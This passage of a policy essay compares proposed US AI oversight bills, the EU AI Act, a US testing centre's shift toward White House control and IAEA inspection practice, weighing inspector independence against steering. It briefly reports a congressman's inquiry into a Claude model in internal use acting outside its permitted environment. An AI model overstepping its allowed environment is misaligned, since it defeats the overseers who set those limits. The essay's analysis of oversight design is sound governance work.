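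Asking for incident reports is sensible, but the warning named no penalty, and a vague threat can give officials more influence than a fixed fine. A developer that knew the maximum fine could decide that a bad demand was worth resisting, but one told only that failure "will not be tolerated" has to guess the penalty and has no ruling to appeal against.

### The three bills in Congress

Three bills, none of which has passed, would replace some of this informal pressure with law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ in who would inspect and what the developer could do while it waited. The table compares them with existing arrangements.

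| Arrangement | Who inspects | Who decides | What may be ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI Office, or experts the Commission appoints | European Commission, subject to the courts | Compliance, risk reduction, restriction, withdrawal or recall; fines |
| White House accord | An auditor the developer hires | A committee of the developer's board | Nothing by law |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent auditors, in the July version | Commerce Department | Suspension of development or deployment |
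| MONITOR Act | Evaluators under the new regulator's rules | The regulator | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The regulator | Blocking of a model; limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to separating the inspector from the decision-maker. In July, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced a version requiring large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports (Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The Commerce secretary could suspend a model's development or deployment (FAI's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*). Trahan has since revised the bill, which sets no binding federal safety standards.

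Without a legal definition of a dangerous model, the auditor and the secretary have to decide case by case what counts as one, which gives each more room to impose personal views. The auditors might also be too lenient. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, praised the bill in a statement published by Capitol Releases and called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers". Competition may make audits cheaper and better. But if developers choose their auditors, it may also reward those who find the fewest problems, as it did in Gujarat before an experiment changed how pollution auditors were paid.

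Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence from the regulator before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, the "voluntary" reviews already work as licences, without published criteria or a right of appeal.

If a developer needs a licence to release a model, an inspector can gain influence over the developer simply by being slow. Suppose each day of delay costs the developer $5 million, and the inspector wants another 30 days of tests. The developer would give up anything worth less than $150 million to avoid the delay, even if the inspector has found no fault and asked for no concession. If the law instead lets developers release a model unless the regulator stops them, a developer gains by dragging out the inspection. A fixed deadline, with a published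 reason for any extension, would limit both problems.

The regulator would also need enough staff to meet the deadline. Commenting on an earlier proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argued that a release requirement is only as strong as the testing agency's capacity. It also suggested that, with only about five frontier developers to assess, a government team could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. That argument is fair as it applies to independence from developers, but it gives less reason to think the team would be independent of the government.

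The draft SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, also called independent monitors within the companies one of the most promising suggestions, and wanted a law to make them compulsory everywhere. A compulsory monitor can't lose its access for criticising the company, which would solve METR's biggest problem. But under the draft, the government could also limit how fast a company improved its models, so an engineer who casually mentioned a promising experiment to an evaluator might be talking to someone whose report could stop it.

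The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Courts would judge the harm and wouldn't have to rely on the regulator's opinion. Most of the draft's measures would start after 18 months.

### The testing centre's new reporting line

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It cannot give developers orders. The June order gave it no role, and the Commerce Department declined to tell Axios why (Axios' *AI+ Government*).

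In November two former officials, who asked not to be named, were cited by the Associated Press as saying that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The centre had no permanent leader. It had lost one director within days of hiring him in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. It had stopped publishing its research, and Congress had been asking why since August. Its budget of $10 million a year was about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

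A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report from The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A Commerce official said that, about six months before, the department's secretary had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre.

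Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and neither shows that anyone changed a finding. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute the centre's results to please the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to Trump could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. They have a point, since a tester can't do much good if nobody important reads its reports, and $10 million is very little for testing the world's most capable models.

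The end of publication matters mainly because outsiders can no longer compare the centre's reports with what the White House does next. They cannot tell whether the White House followed a finding, ignored it or had someone rewrite it.

The reporting line also reverses the usual worry about steering, because a White House that controls the centre's staff and budget can influence which models it tests and which results it mentions. The White House could have the centre go easy on a company it liked and examine a critic closely, even if the testers never said anything untrue. A fixed term for the director and a duty to publish findings when they go to the White House would protect the centre better than just moving its staff back to the Commerce Department.

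### A British refusal and a congressman's letters

On 9 September, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the British AI Security Institute. Some people in Britain feared that only the US government would review frontier models. The same day, Anthropic promised METR "wide-ranging access".

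Anthropic may have had good reasons, and the institute's July test had shown that outside testing can endanger other people. But Anthropic was free to decide because the institute tests by agreement. A developer that refuses the European Commission access for an evaluation can be fined, and one that refuses the US government might lose contracts. A developer that can't satisfy everyone will turn away whoever can do the least about it, so an institute with excellent testers and no legal power may get less access than a weaker team that works for a powerful government.

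Representative Greg Casar also had trouble getting documents. In his second letter to Anthropic about Claude's break-ins, dated 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not released the logs or fully answered most of his questions. He still wanted to know, for example, how often a model in internal use had acted outside its permitted environment during the past year.

Anthropic had told Casar that its production safeguards would have prevented the behaviour. He called this "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate" without the logs. He was right that he couldn't check it, but Anthropic was preparing to share transcripts with METR, an outside group it had chosen.

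Anthropic had some reason not to publish raw logs, since they could help attackers, but that doesn't explain why a congressional committee couldn't read them in confidence. One member can't compel a company to answer, but a committee can issue a subpoena, and Casar's party takes control of the House in January 2027.

Casar's letter also moved beyond read access towards control, by asking whether Anthropic would hold back comparable training runs or deployments until METR finished its review. He only asked about a pause, but if a law required one, METR's timetable would determine when Anthropic could train its next model, even if METR found nothing wrong.

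### How nuclear inspectors report

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has separated inspection from decision-making for decades. Its inspectors count nuclear material, take samples, and check seals and cameras. They can't shut down a reactor. If they find that a country has broken its commitments, they report to the agency's director general, who passes the report to a board of 35 member states. The board can refer the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

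The separation gives the accused country several chances to answer, but it also slows enforcement. In November 2003, the director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that Iran had concealed nuclear work for many years. The board didn't formally find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005, partly because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with it. The case reached the Security Council in early 2006, and the council imposed the first sanctions that December, three years after the report.

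The board also has a lot of discretion. In 2004 it expressed concern about undeclared nuclear experiments in South Korea but did not find the country non-compliant. In 2011 it referred Syria to the Security Council, which took no action. The inspectors couldn't dictate the outcome in any of these cases, and member states' political interests influenced it a good deal.

People outside the system can also use a finding. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board again found Iran in non-compliance. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and Iran accused the agency of helping to justify the attack. The vote probably wasn't the cause, since Israel had prepared the attack long before. But Iran then suspended its cooperation with the agency, and inspectors could no longer monitor much of the programme. An AI evaluator could lose access in the same way if a government or a rival used its report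 for something the evaluator never recommended.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, so a nuclear inspector can say how much is missing and why it matters. AI evaluators have no comparable quantity for scheming. An AI board that received a disputed finding would therefore depend more on the inspector's judgement than the IAEA's board does, unless it had its own technical staff.

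### What separation changes

Separation makes wrongful orders less likely and wrongful inaction more likely. Suppose that an inspector wrongly condemns 10% of safe models and wrongly clears 10% of dangerous ones, and that a separate decision-maker makes independent mistakes at the same rates. If an order needs both to agree, the rates become:

| | One body decides | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|
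| Safe model blocked | 10% | 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% |
| Dangerous model allowed | 10% | 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% |

The figures are invented, and both rates return to 10% if the decision-maker approves whatever the inspector recommends.

Separation therefore prevents some steering by inspectors, but it moves part of the power to the decision-maker, which can also influence inspectors through their budget, their appointments and the questions it gives them. This is usually a good trade, because a public body that issues an order can be required to give reasons and defend them in court. A developer that quietly follows a hint has no order to appeal. For the same reason, the Commission's formal powers may be safer than Washington's informal ones, even though they are much larger on paper.

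A government can also give an overseer the power to make a developer open its records without the power to tell the developer what to do with its model. The British institute and Casar could not compel access, and their jobs did not require control over the model. A law that punished developers for refusing access would have helped both without letting either decide what Anthropic could release.

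In an emergency, three years would be far too long to wait, and even three days might be. British workplace safety inspectors can order an employer to stop an activity immediately if they believe it risks serious injury, and the employer can appeal to a tribunal. An AI inspector could have a similar but shorter power, to halt a model for perhaps 72 hours unless a separate body extended the order. The inspector couldn't retrain the model or choose the remedy, and a developer that thought the stop was unjustified would get a hearing within days.
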